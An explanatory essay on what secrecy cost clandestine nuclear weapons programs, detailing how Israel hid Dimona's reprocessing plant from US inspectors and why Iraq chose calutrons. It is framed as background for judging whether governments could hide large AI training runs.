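# What Secrecy Cost Clandestine Nuclear Weapons Programs, and What That Predicts About Hidden AI Training

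## What does a secret nuclear weapons program have to hide?

A clandestine nuclear weapons program is a government's effort to acquire nuclear weapons, or the plants that make material for them, without other governments noticing. Israel, Iraq, Libya, Iran, South Africa and Syria each kept at least part of their nuclear work secret. Between China's first nuclear test in 1964 and the early 1990s, no country openly said it was developing nuclear weapons, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress. India set off a nuclear device in 1974 but described the explosion as peaceful.

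Governments hide nuclear weapons programs because discovery can isolate a country and deprive it of trade, imported technology and foreign assistance. Suspicion alone can lead to an air raid, as it did in 1981, when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had started operating.

A government that wants to hide a nuclear weapons program may build a smaller plant, use a slower method or pay middlemen to buy what it needs. The concealment premium is the extra money, extra time or lost output that a program accepts to avoid notice, compared with the same program run openly. Its size matters to anyone who designs inspections, and lately to people outside the nuclear field. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied the nuclear record to judge whether states could check each other's compliance with rules on training AI models, which takes thousands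 of specialized chips. This raises questions much like the nuclear ones, namely whether a government could hide such a training run and what it would give up to do so.

### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear weapon needs some kilograms of a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. States have two practical ways to make it.

The first starts from natural uranium, of which only 0.7% is the isotope U-235. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which is almost identical chemically, so the two are hard to separate by ordinary chemistry. Most enrichment plants use the slight difference in weight instead. Secret programs have repeatedly used two kinds of machine. A calutron separates the isotopes with electric and magnetic fields, which is called electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form at high speed and uses far less power. Uranium with 20%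 or more U-235 counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons usually use about 90%, while most power reactors run on 2 to 5%.

The separative work unit (SWU) is the standard measure of enrichment effort. It reflects both how much uranium a plant handles and how far it separates the isotopes. A single centrifuge does very little of this work. One Iraqi trial centrifuge produced 1.9 SWU a year in 1990, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, and international inspectors estimated that Iraq would have needed 1,600 to 2,000 machines of another design to make about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. A plant that starts with low-enriched uranium can more than double its output of weapon-grade material, so a country with a stockpile of civilian fuel can produce that material faster.

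The second route uses a reactor, which turns part of the U-238 in its uranium fuel into plutonium. Workers must then chemically extract the plutonium from the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive. This step is called reprocessing. A reactor with a thermal power of 30 megawatts makes roughly 10 kg of plutonium in a year of near-continuous running.

To compare such quantities, officials use the "significant quantity" defined by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for HEU, 25 kg of contained U-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90%. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that it is a planning value that sets how often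 inspectors must visit, though people often misread it as the minimum for one bomb. Moore also notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would need about twice as many plutonium inspections, which its members would have to fund, so the value is a political matter as well as a technical one. It is still adequate as a rough unit for comparing programs.

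Making the fissile material accounts for most of a weapons program's cost, time and visible facilities. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that it is likely to cost many times as much as designing and building the rest of the weapon. Its estimates, in 1992 dollars, were as follows.

| Plant | Yearly output | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor of several hundred megawatts (thermal) | About 100 kg of plutonium at 300 megawatts | $400 million to $1 billion |
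| Centrifuge plant | 300 kg of HEU | $100 million to $500 million, without research |
| Calutron plant | 15 kg of HEU | At least $200 million |
| Small centrifuge plant, in a country that has already mastered the machines | 30 kg of HEU | Perhaps $2 million to $5 million |

The reactor would also take five to seven years to build and require about 200 to 275 engineers and technicians, though other experts thought the true figures could be twice as high. Per kilogram of yearly output, the calutron plant costs between 8 and 40 times as much as the larger centrifuge plant, partly because small plants cost more per unit than big ones. For the plant in the last row, the Office of Technology Assessment warned that building and running it in secret might raise the cost "substantially", but gave no figure.

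A state can do the rest of the work in advance and in modest buildings. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that a state with everything else ready needs only seven to ten days to turn plutonium or HEU metal into weapon components. Producing that material is the long and conspicuous part, so outside efforts to stop or detect a program have concentrated on the production plants.

### What inspectors checked before 1991, and after

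Safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, obliges every member except the five recognized nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The state declares what material it has and where, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the state's records.

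The audit worked well for what a state declared, but it could miss what the state left off its list. The agreements applied to all nuclear material, declared or not, but in practice inspectors went to declared sites. The treaty gave the IAEA no "hunting license", in the Office of Technology Assessment's phrase, to check that no others existed. The agency could request a "special inspection" of a suspect place, but by late 1993 it had carried out none at an undeclared site outside Iraq, and North Korea had refused the agency's first formal request. A later Office of Technology Assessment study noted that the agency's members had never given it the political support or the resources to search for covert plants. A government could also build most of an enrichment plant before having to report it, because until 1992 the design was due only 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant.

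The discovery of Iraq's secret program after the 1991 Gulf War forced a change in nuclear safeguards. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995) described the traditional work of watching known sites as "probably not the most important part" of the problem. From 1992 the IAEA asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. It put this rule into effect through exchanges of letters with individual governments. In 1993 it began a reform program to test whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. That program led to the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved on 15 May 1997.

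A state that concludes an Additional Protocol also reports its trade in specified nuclear equipment and materials to the IAEA, declares certain non-nuclear buildings, such as those next to a nuclear plant, and admits inspectors to them. The protocol makes it politically much easier to inspect a suspect site, as Baker points out, but the agency still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. The IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the country has both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force.

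Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, while the older one repeatedly missed undeclared plants. However, a plant that nobody has found would not appear in the record. Coverage is also incomplete. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on specified items. A hidden plant in those countries would therefore mainly have to evade foreign intelligence.

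### What each route gives off

A signature is anything observable that an activity gives off, and enrichment plants vary widely in how much they give off. Calutrons use a great deal of electricity and turn it into heat, which overhead sensors might detect at a plant producing perhaps ten bombs' worth of material a year. Centrifuges give off much less, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered them relatively easy to hide, though instruments can detect their noise and radio emissions at close range. Any enrichment plant may also leave traces of uranium in nearby soil or water, and a U-235 share that differs from the natural 0.7% is strong evidence of enrichment.

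The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the plutonium route is generally easier to detect than a small secret enrichment plant, because of the reactor and reprocessing it requires. A reactor of 40 to 50 megawatts, which can make enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year, should be easy to see from above with infrared sensors if it stands in open country. It also needs fuel and, if it runs on natural uranium, large amounts of very pure graphite or heavy water. Reprocessing, which separates the plutonium from the used fuel, releases radioactive gases, mainly krypton-85. Measurements at the US plant at Savannah River suggested that sensors could detect this gas from 10 km or more away, even if the facility were small.

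Both routes also produce other signs. Construction crews dig and pour concrete, and soldiers appear around a supposedly ordinary factory. Buyers order high-strength steel, vacuum equipment or high-voltage power supplies. Each of these has civilian uses, but one country buying a whole set of them is stronger evidence than any single purchase. Scientists abroad are suddenly called home or stop publishing. A program that employs more people also has more people who could reveal it.

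Few of these signs prove anything alone. Heat, for example, is most useful for telling when a known plant starts and stops. The Office of Technology Assessment listed what an observer could in principle notice, but deliberately did not assess whether intelligence services would notice it and connect the evidence in time. It also wrote before private companies sold detailed satellite images. Its list is best read as a guide to which activities are exposed, and the odds of discovery have to be estimated from actual cases.

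### The site, the purpose and the purchases

A government with a secret nuclear weapons program may hide the site, its purpose, or the purchases. If it hides the site, outsiders do not know that a nuclear plant exists there. It can hide the purpose of a known site by calling a weapons plant a research center, or by doing undeclared work inside a facility that inspectors already visit. Iraq did such work on a small scale when it irradiated undeclared uranium in its Russian-supplied research reactor. A government can hide purchases by using front companies and a plausible civilian customer. Iraq's nuclear buyers used the country's petrochemical industry as this kind of cover.

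Most programs combined these methods, but each creates different problems. A hidden site limits the plant itself, because its size, heat and power supply could all reveal it. A known site with a false purpose can be as large as its cover story allows, but the program must keep visitors from seeing or sampling rooms that would reveal its real purpose. Secret purchasing means higher prices, longer waits and parts that may not fit together, whether the site is hidden or known.

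A program can also be partly secret. The Office of Technology Assessment looked at Iraq and South Africa and concluded that a determined state can hide the size and details of its program, "though certainly not all evidence of its existence". Foreign governments can be fairly sure that a program exists and still badly misjudge how far along it is, which may be enough to let the state finish before anyone intervenes.

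### Concealment, protection and self-reliance

Secret programs made some odd or expensive choices for reasons other than secrecy. One reason was protection. Burying a site helps it survive an attack, and a state may want that even if the site's location is known. Another was self-reliance, which means making at home what foreign suppliers refuse to sell. After India's 1974 test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrain sales of equipment for making bomb material. Complete plants became very hard to buy, but parts for older methods, such as calutrons, remained easier to get. A government that picked an old and wasteful method may have been avoiding attention or using what it could obtain.

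One decision often serves all these purposes. A tunnel hides a plant from satellites and shields it from bombs. A domestic workshop gets around an embargo and leaves no foreign invoice. Attributing the whole cost to secrecy would therefore overstate the concealment premium, sometimes greatly. A useful test is whether the government would have made the same choice without its other motives. For example, would it still have dug the tunnel if it had feared no attack, or built the workshop if it could have bought the parts freely and openly?

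The best-known estimate of what secrecy costs comes from the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote that a full-scale domestic program, "especially if clandestine" and without outside expertise, can cost 10 to 50 times as much as a program for one or two bombs carried out largely in the open or with foreign help. The two programs also differ in size and access to expertise, so the multiple does not measure the cost of secrecy alone.

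The premium for secrecy includes delays and lost output, which a budget does not show, as well as money. The money is the easiest to trace, at least where inspectors later obtained the accounts. Delays are harder to attribute to secrecy because programs ran late for many reasons, including bad management and technical failure. Lost output is harder still, because someone has to estimate what larger or steadier plant the program would otherwise have had and how much material it would have made. An openly declared weapons program might also have met sanctions, an embargo or bombs, so the cheap, undisturbed open program used for comparison was often not an option. For some governments, secrecy may have been the better choice overall, even with a large premium.

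## How did Israel hide plutonium production from American inspectors?

Israel built a reactor and a plutonium plant near Dimona, in the Negev desert, between about 1958 and 1965. The US government identified the reactor in 1960 and sent scientists to inspect it almost every year for the rest of the decade, but the scientists never found the plant. Israel first tried to hide the whole site. When that failed, it hid the site's purpose, and this second effort lasted much longer.

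### The French agreement and the plant outside it

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, began a secret study of a weapons option in 1955 and gave the job to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defense ministry. The historian Avner Cohen, author of *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), and William Burr of the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US records, have made many of the American documents on the program public. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) recounts that Israel first turned to the United States, asking in 1956 for help with a 10-megawatt reactor and for 10 tons of heavy water. American officials replied that a reactor able to make plutonium would need stricter safeguards, and Israel dropped the request.

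France was more willing, though it first offered a small research reactor with no reprocessing plant. In autumn 1956, France, Britain and Israel fought Egypt in the Suez campaign, and the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against all three. Afterwards Peres could ask for what Israel really wanted, and in October 1957 he signed for a plutonium-producing reactor about the size of the French one at Marcoule. Israel bought the reprocessing plant separately from a French company, Saint-Gobain, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), a collection of declassified records with commentary by Cohen and Burr. The company kept working after President de Gaulle ended his government's part in the project in 1960. Very few people in either country knew about the reprocessing plant, which was to extend six stories underground.

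Norway agreed in February 1959 to sell Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which went there directly from Britain. The United States unknowingly helped hide the Dimona reactor by giving Israel a 1-megawatt research reactor at Soreq under its Atoms for Peace program, because the two were easy to confuse. When the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental reactor" in April 1958, American analysts assumed he meant Soreq.

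### How Washington found the reactor

The excavation at Dimona was too large to go unnoticed, so Israeli officials had to explain it. At various times they told Americans it was a textile plant, a metallurgical laboratory, a weather station, an agricultural experiment station or part of a new university. At least one of these stories may have been improvised. Addy Cohen, a Treasury official, told the US ambassador during a helicopter flight in September 1960 that the site was a textile plant. That December he told American diplomats, "that was our story at the time". But in 2015, aged 87, he told Avner Cohen and William Burr that he had made it up on the spot.

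The earliest report of the reactor in the declassified US files dates from late July 1960. An employee of the American company that installed the Soreq reactor told the embassy he had heard from an Israeli oil executive that French crews were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. In November, Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, returned from a visit to Israel convinced that the country had a large secret project. He had heard one researcher mention work with gram quantities of plutonium. Military attachés took photographs that clearly showed the reactor dome.

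American intelligence agencies reviewed why they had been so slow to understand the project, and concluded in January 1961 that the government had held enough information to do so at least a year earlier. For example, a June 1959 memo about the Norwegian heavy water never got past the middle levels of the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency then in charge of American nuclear work. According to the later recollection of Dino Brugioni, a CIA photo analyst, President Eisenhower saw spy-plane pictures of the excavation in 1958 and did not react.

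Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament on 21 December 1960 that Dimona was a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and Israel said its power was 24 megawatts. Cohen and Burr argue that if the United States had discovered the project a year or two sooner, American pressure on France and Norway might have ended it. If they are right, a few thin cover stories gave Israel the time it most needed and cost it almost nothing.

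### What the visitors saw

Ben-Gurion agreed in January 1961 to let American scientists visit, provided nothing leaked. Two went that May, and the Atomic Energy Commission's *Visit to Israel by U. M. Staebler and J. W. Croach, Jr* (1961) is the official record of their trip. They found the reactor "entirely as advertised", in words quoted by the journalist Walter Pincus (2015). Later that month Ben-Gurion told President Kennedy that Israel might in a few years build a pilot plant to separate plutonium, but did not intend to develop a weapons capacity "now".

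In April 1963 Kennedy's ambassador asked Israel for full access twice a year, and Ben-Gurion offered annual visits of the kind already made, according to Brubeck's (1963) report to the White House in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*. In the exchange that followed, Kennedy warned that American commitment to and support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without inspections (National Security Archive, *The Battle of the Letters, 1963*, 2024). Levi Eshkol, who succeeded Ben-Gurion that summer, accepted "periodic visits" in principle but avoided committing to two a year.

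The visits were short, and Israel set the terms. The team of January 1964 spent about eleven hours at Dimona and believed it had inspected every significant facility. Before the next visit, the State Department asked for at least two full days, access to all facilities and operating records, and the right to take independent measurements and account for any plutonium. Eshkol refused, saying the Americans were to come as "invited guests" and not as inspectors. On the next visit, the team spent about ten and a half hours at the site, on a Saturday, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's report (1965).

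*How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) reports that Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. They had to disguise the underground plant and parts of the site above ground to fit the story that Dimona was a center for training Israelis in nuclear power. In 1965 the director told the American inspectors that used fuel would probably go back to France. The inspectors also heard that Dimona had no approved research program and no budget for the coming year, and they left thinking the place was in disarray. Cohen and Burr suspect that this impression may also have been part of the deception.

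| Visit | What the American team concluded | Progress of the secret work, by later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | The reactor matched Israel's description | Reactor under construction |
| January 1964 | Israel's present intention was research | Reactor complete or nearly so, underground plant unfinished |
| January 1965 | No near-term possibility of a weapons program | Underground plant finished at about this time |
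| April 1966 | Research was the most probable use | Plutonium production starting that year |
| April 1967 | No reprocessing plant existed or was under construction | First two or three devices assembled about a month later |

The 1967 inspection team estimated that the reactor had run on only about a third of the available days. Cohen and Burr write that Israel was in fact reprocessing the reactor's fuel every six months.

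The two historians count eight visits between 1961 and 1969 in their 2025 article and nine in the 2020 collection. The lower count appears to leave out a limited visit in 1962.

### Which parts of the story rest on later testimony

American officials recorded the cover stories, the restrictions and the teams' conclusions at the time. But no visitor saw the underground plant, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who spoke later. In October 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, revealed it in the London *Sunday Times*. Francis Perrin, who had run French atomic energy from 1951 to 1970, then confirmed that Dimona's planners had conceived it as a complete weapons complex. Israeli government papers that became public by accident record Prime Minister Eshkol telling colleagues that he feared the American scientists would discover the plant and expose him as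 a liar. The accounts of a worker, a supplier and a prime minister thus agree, and historians now treat the plant's existence as settled.

The details of how Israel deceived the inspectors are less certain. The best-known account is Hersh's *The Samson Option*, a 1991 book based largely on interviews. According to a summary on Bunk, a history website, it describes fake walls around the elevators to the plant and a false control room whose computer-driven instruments appeared to measure the output of a 24-megawatt reactor. *Dimona*, a floor-by-floor description, also mentions a corridor that Israeli staff bricked up whenever American inspectors came. These accounts are plausible, since something must have kept visitors away from the elevators, but the declassified American reports cannot confirm them because the inspectors noticed nothing. The account of Israel assembling its first devices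 in 1967 also relies on one participant's testimony, which became public only in 2017, after his death.

### What American intelligence suspected

Before American inspectors first visited Dimona, US intelligence had already reported that the project included a plutonium separation plant. The report came on 2 December 1960 from the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which pooled the agencies' nuclear intelligence. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) calls it the only known US intelligence report to say unequivocally that the project included such a plant. The head of the AEC told Eisenhower the same thing on 19 December.

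The finding disappeared from later estimates. Nobody has explained why, but perhaps too few people knew of it. From 1961 analysts assumed that Israel had no reprocessing plant. They thought building one would take a new political decision and then about two years of work, and they expected to notice if Israel did so. Each visit that found no plant seemed to confirm that there wasn't one.

This led American officials to suspect the wrong things. In October 1964 Eshkol asked President Johnson to postpone the next visit until after Israel's elections in November 1965. The State Department, the CIA and the AEC called his reason "flimsy" and calculated that two years without a visit would let Israel produce 6 to 12 kg of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. Cohen and Burr conclude that Eshkol's political worries were real. The deception was working, so he did not need a gap between visits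 to continue the secret work.

Others considered evidence from outside the site. Israel had secretly bought 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina and ordered a missile from France that could carry a nuclear warhead. Robert Webber, the science attaché in Tel Aviv, was sure that Israel wanted weapons. After talks in Israel in January 1965, Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told the embassy he believed the country had already begun a weapons program. Neither man had evidence of a reprocessing plant.

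The inspectors had some doubts. After the 1966 visit, the Atomic Energy Commission (1966) said there was a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kg of plutonium since January 1965, less than half of the IAEA's significant quantity. It recommended that intelligence agencies watch the whole country for a hidden plant.

In early 1967 Israeli sources told the US embassy that a separation plant at Dimona was finished or nearly so, that the reactor was running at full capacity, and that Israel could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. In the memo *Nuclear Developments*, Hughes (1967), the State Department's intelligence chief, called the allegations "plausible" but could neither prove nor disprove them. He wrote that Israel could have installed a small plant since the last visit with no new construction visible from outside, but he thought a plant of the alleged capacity could not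 have fitted unseen into the complex the visitors knew. His reasoning was sound, but it applied only to the buildings they had been shown. Walworth Barbour, the ambassador, was even more skeptical. A note published with *Rusk Concerned About Israel's Nuclear Capability* quotes his impression that Dimona was "not running at full blast". An American team visited six weeks after the Hughes memo, and it is unclear whether they knew of the allegations.

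### What the deception cost

American officials disagreed about the price of the whole project. In early December 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter put the reactor at $40 million to $80 million. Eleven days later Eisenhower cited evidence for $100 million to $200 million. The embassy in Tel Aviv gave the lowest estimate, $17.8 million in foreign currency plus 29.2 million Israeli pounds. The *Jerusalem Post* reported 250 million pounds, and Addy Cohen said only that Israel had not "spent that much yet". None of these figures separates the cost of concealment from the cost of the plant, and the gaps between them are probably far larger than what Israel spent on deception.

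Less is known about the private funding. The French foreign minister told Herter that he assumed the money had come from the United States, and Herter believed that Israel had diverted both government aid and private donations. A Treasury official suspected that the money came from American Jewish charities, whose donations were tax-deductible. Nobody at these meetings estimated the size of the donations, and Eisenhower admitted that his government did not know where Israel had found the funds. Money from outside the state budget helped hide the program as well as fund it. In 1967 Hughes saw nothing remarkable in the $13.7 million that Israel openly budgeted for atomic energy.

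The deception did require some extra spending. Israel had to dig deep, occupy the staff for weeks before each visit and, if Hersh is right, build a second control room. Some of the digging might have made sense even without American visits, because the depth also gave protection, and Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had said that an Israeli nuclear weapons program would mean war. The false walls and the few weeks of lost work a year cost little compared with the missile program. *The Samson Option* cites a former Israeli official who remembered that program's long-range price as $850 million, more than the country's whole defense budget for 1967.

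Little evidence suggests that concealment caused much delay. American intelligence had predicted weapons-grade plutonium by 1963–64, and Israel reportedly began producing it in 1966. The underground plant ran late and was the last part of the complex to be ready, but the available accounts do not attribute this to secrecy. France's official withdrawal in 1960 is at least as likely a cause. There is also no evidence that Israel chose a smaller reactor to avoid attention. It enlarged the original one and then understated its purpose.

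Secrecy had more serious diplomatic consequences. Israel turned to France largely because the American offer came with strict safeguards, and then depended on a supplier whose government changed its mind. Norway obtained the right to inspect how Israel used the heavy water. Israel would have needed foreign help anyway, so secrecy explains only part of this dependence.

Secrecy also weakened the bomb as a deterrent, because a weapon deters less when its owner must deny having it. After Israel convinced American scientists that Dimona was peaceful, Washington wanted to tell Egypt so. Eshkol objected for months in 1964 because he wanted Nasser to remain uncertain. Johnson replied that a frightened Nasser might build up his forces faster or attack first. Eshkol gave way in June, during a state visit to Washington, though no record has surfaced of any message reaching Nasser. No estimate of Dimona's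 cost includes this loss of deterrence.

### Is hiding a purpose cheaper than hiding a site?

Dimona supports the claim that a site's purpose can stay hidden longer than the site itself, mainly because Israel tried to hide both. Hiding the site worked for about two years of construction, then failed, as it was bound to once a reactor dome stood in open desert. Hiding the purpose worked at least until 1967, and the public had no detailed account until 1986. It also let Israel use French engineers, build in plain view, and run a full-sized reactor under an official explanation. A program that had to hide the reactor itself would have needed to make it much smaller or put it underground.

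The comparison is imperfect, however, because the reprocessing plant was itself a hidden facility, though on a known site, and needed its own excavation and supplier. Israel saved money by hiding one building instead of an entire complex, but in exchange it had to admit foreign scientists, and on every visit one of them could have exposed the plant by entering the wrong corridor.

Critics often object that the deception succeeded only because Washington chose not to press, and they are partly right. Hersh claims that senior Americans at times "willfully ignored" the secret. The Eisenhower administration had only weeks left in office and avoided a confrontation. Johnson's officials planned gradually increasing pressure in case Israel cancelled the 1965 visit, but accepted Eshkol's terms when he refused theirs. One of them, Rodger Davies, doubted that even cutting off aid would make Israel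 comply. The limits of the visits were publicly known within a few years. JTA's *U.S. Experts Find Israel Reactor Is Not Producing Atomic Weapons*, a press report on the 1966 visit, noted that a yearly inspection was said to be inconclusive.

But Kennedy pressed Israel hard enough to threaten the relationship, and American officials seem, from their memos of the mid-1960s, to have been worried and mistaken. They debated how soon Israel could build a reprocessing plant, which would have been strange if they knew it already had one. Washington fought for the right to visit, then accepted visits too limited to answer its main question. Two days on site with independent measurements of the reactor's output might well have revealed missing plutonium, even if nobody found the elevators. The objection is therefore too strong for the years before 1967, although American restraint clearly made the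 deception easier.

It fits the end of the decade better. In 1969 the Nixon administration debated whether it could still stop Israel or should find "ground rules" for living with a nuclear Israel, according to the National Security Archive (2006). Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a secret understanding that year. The visits stopped, and both governments came to want Israel to stay silent about its weapons.

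## Why did Iraq build calutrons, and what did the choice cost?

Iraq spent most of the 1980s trying to make highly enriched uranium with calutrons, a method the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. It never made enough for a bomb. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992) estimate that the weapons program was worth $5 billion to $10 billion in total and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Davis and Kay had both served on the international teams that inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and uncovered the calutrons.

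### What the Osirak strike changed

Before 1981 Iraq, like Israel at Dimona, hoped to get plutonium from a French reactor that everyone knew about. France sold Iraq the 40-megawatt Osirak reactor in 1976, and Israel bombed it in June 1981, just before it was due to start. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997), the main history of Iraq's efforts to make bomb material, reports that Iraqi scientists thought the reactor could make at most 2 kg of plutonium a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice that, and Israeli estimates about four times. At those rates Iraq would have needed one to four years to make the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

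Iraq would also have had to deceive the IAEA's inspectors and the French government, which had promised to shut down the Osirak reactor if it detected weapons work, according to an article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college. Iraq always denied any such plan. Davis and Kay wrote that its real intentions for the reactor were still unknown.

Scholars disagree about what the strike achieved. Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concludes that the strike triggered a new covert weapons program but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who led the program, told inspectors that enrichment could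 not have gone ahead without the attack. He had an obvious interest in blaming Israel, but the dates support his claim. Iraq's leaders approved an enrichment program in late 1981 and set up an office to run it in January 1982.

The idea of using calutrons predated the strike. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) describes an Iraqi engineer's 1979 visit to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, where he asked detailed questions about a large magnet. Gsponer, who worked there, concluded that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium. The visit would be weak evidence by itself, because the physicist who answered the questions saw nothing special in it. But Albright notes that Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear official, and Iraqi documents also date the first related work to the 1970s. The strike probably turned a side interest into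 the main program.

The strike also changed what Iraq had to hide. With a declared reactor, Iraq would have needed to conceal only the reactor's purpose. After the strike, it failed to buy a replacement and resolved to keep all unsafeguarded work strictly secret, which meant hiding entire plants. Iraq studied putting reactors underground to protect them from air attack but gave up because of the cost, according to *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of inspection findings from the Federation of American Scientists. It also designed its own reactor but let the project lapse in 1988 because the calutrons had priority for resources.

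### Why Iraq chose an abandoned method

In 1981 Iraqi scientists compared ways to enrich uranium. They ranked calutrons first, followed by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. They considered centrifuges too difficult.

Calutrons appealed to Iraq for several reasons. The United States had published most of its wartime work on them between the late 1940s and the mid-1950s because it believed no country would use such an inefficient method to make bomb material. The main equipment was not on international export control lists. The machines were large and had few fast-moving parts, which suited engineers with little experience. Iraq also had cheap electricity and hydroelectric capacity that was often idle.

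Jafar recommended calutrons partly because of his training, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *EMIS Procurement*. He had worked on particle accelerators in Britain and at CERN, and calutrons use similar magnets and vacuum equipment. His background may also help explain why calutrons kept their priority for so long. The leaders of the rival enrichment group later told inspectors that Jafar cared mainly about his own method.

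The evidence that Iraq chose calutrons for secrecy is mixed. Davis and Kay report that Iraqi officials told inspectors they had rejected gaseous diffusion partly because buying the supplies would attract attention. But Iraq worked on diffusion from about 1982 until 1989, and Albright describes serious technical trouble with the barriers and compressors, so secrecy was at most part of the reason diffusion failed.

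The lack of export controls does not prove that Iraq chose calutrons for secrecy either. An openly declared weapons program would have wanted uncontrolled parts even more, because suppliers would have refused it everything else. A calutron plant is also hard to disguise from above because it uses so much power. According to Albright, the drawbacks that the Iraqi scientists listed in 1981 were the long development time, the high cost, the labor and the waste of uranium, but not visibility.

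Iraq probably chose calutrons mainly because it thought it could make them work. Secrecy had more influence on how Iraq then bought the parts, built the plants and used foreign advice.

### Why a calutron plant is slow and power-hungry

A calutron sends a thin beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms slightly more, so the two isotopes land in different places. A stronger beam spreads out and blurs the separation, so the beam must stay weak and each machine collects very little. Erkman and colleagues calculate that a plant making 50 kg of U-235 a year would need more than a thousand machines.

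The process also runs in batches, so workers have to stop each machine, take out the collected uranium, recover it chemically, clean the interior and start again. Much of the uranium misses the collectors and has to be recovered too. The product then has to go through a second set of machines to reach weapon grade. Iraq tried to save labor by controlling the machines with computers.

Calutrons use far more electricity than other enrichment methods. By the enrichment industry's usual figures, gaseous diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU), and a modern centrifuge plant takes about 50. Tarmiya, Iraq's main calutron plant, had a 175-megawatt substation and was designed to produce about 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, which would have required roughly 3,000 SWU. If the plant had drawn full power all year, it would have used about 500,000 kilowatt-hours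 per SWU. This rough upper limit is 200 times the figure for diffusion and 10,000 times the figure for centrifuges.

The real figure would have been lower, because substations have spare capacity and the site also had chemical plants to run. Even so, FAS reports that enriching power-reactor fuel in calutrons would take about five times as much energy as the reactor could produce from it. That makes it hard to believe Jafar's initial claim to inspectors that the program was partly meant to supply a future nuclear power industry.

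Iraq could afford the electricity for its calutrons. The greater risk was that someone would notice the power supply, so Iraq buried the lines to Tarmiya to hide how much electricity the plant used.

### What the plants were meant to produce, and what they did

A Yugoslav state company built Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, in the late 1980s. Iraqi crews built a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km northwest of Baghdad. The table compares Iraq's plans with its progress by the time the bombing began in January 1991.

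| | Plan | Position in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, machines | 90 by early 1993 | 8 |
| Tarmiya, output | 13 to 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year | About 685 g in total, enriched to about 4% |
| Ash Sharqat | The same as Tarmiya, with machines from the mid-1990s | Construction 80 to 90% complete, no machines |
| Centrifuge plant | 1,000 machines making 10 kg a year, from 1994 | Single machines on test |

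In November 1990, their best month, the eight machines at Tarmiya produced about 5% of what the design called for, and at a much lower enrichment, according to Albright's calculations from figures Iraq declared in 1991. They broke down constantly. The experimental machines at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, were in their third year and still ran at their intended strength only about 15% of the time.

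Together the two sites had made about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium and a few grams of HEU. Hamza claimed that the program made all of the HEU in 1989 to quiet critics of Jafar, who was far behind schedule. Iraqi records fit his account, showing no HEU production before or after that year.

Other sources give slightly different totals, except for the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, which mentions only "micrograms of enriched uranium". The group searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion and found that the program had ended in 1991, contrary to prewar claims. Its figure is hard to reconcile with Iraq's own declarations and the monthly reports that inspectors seized, which are better evidence.

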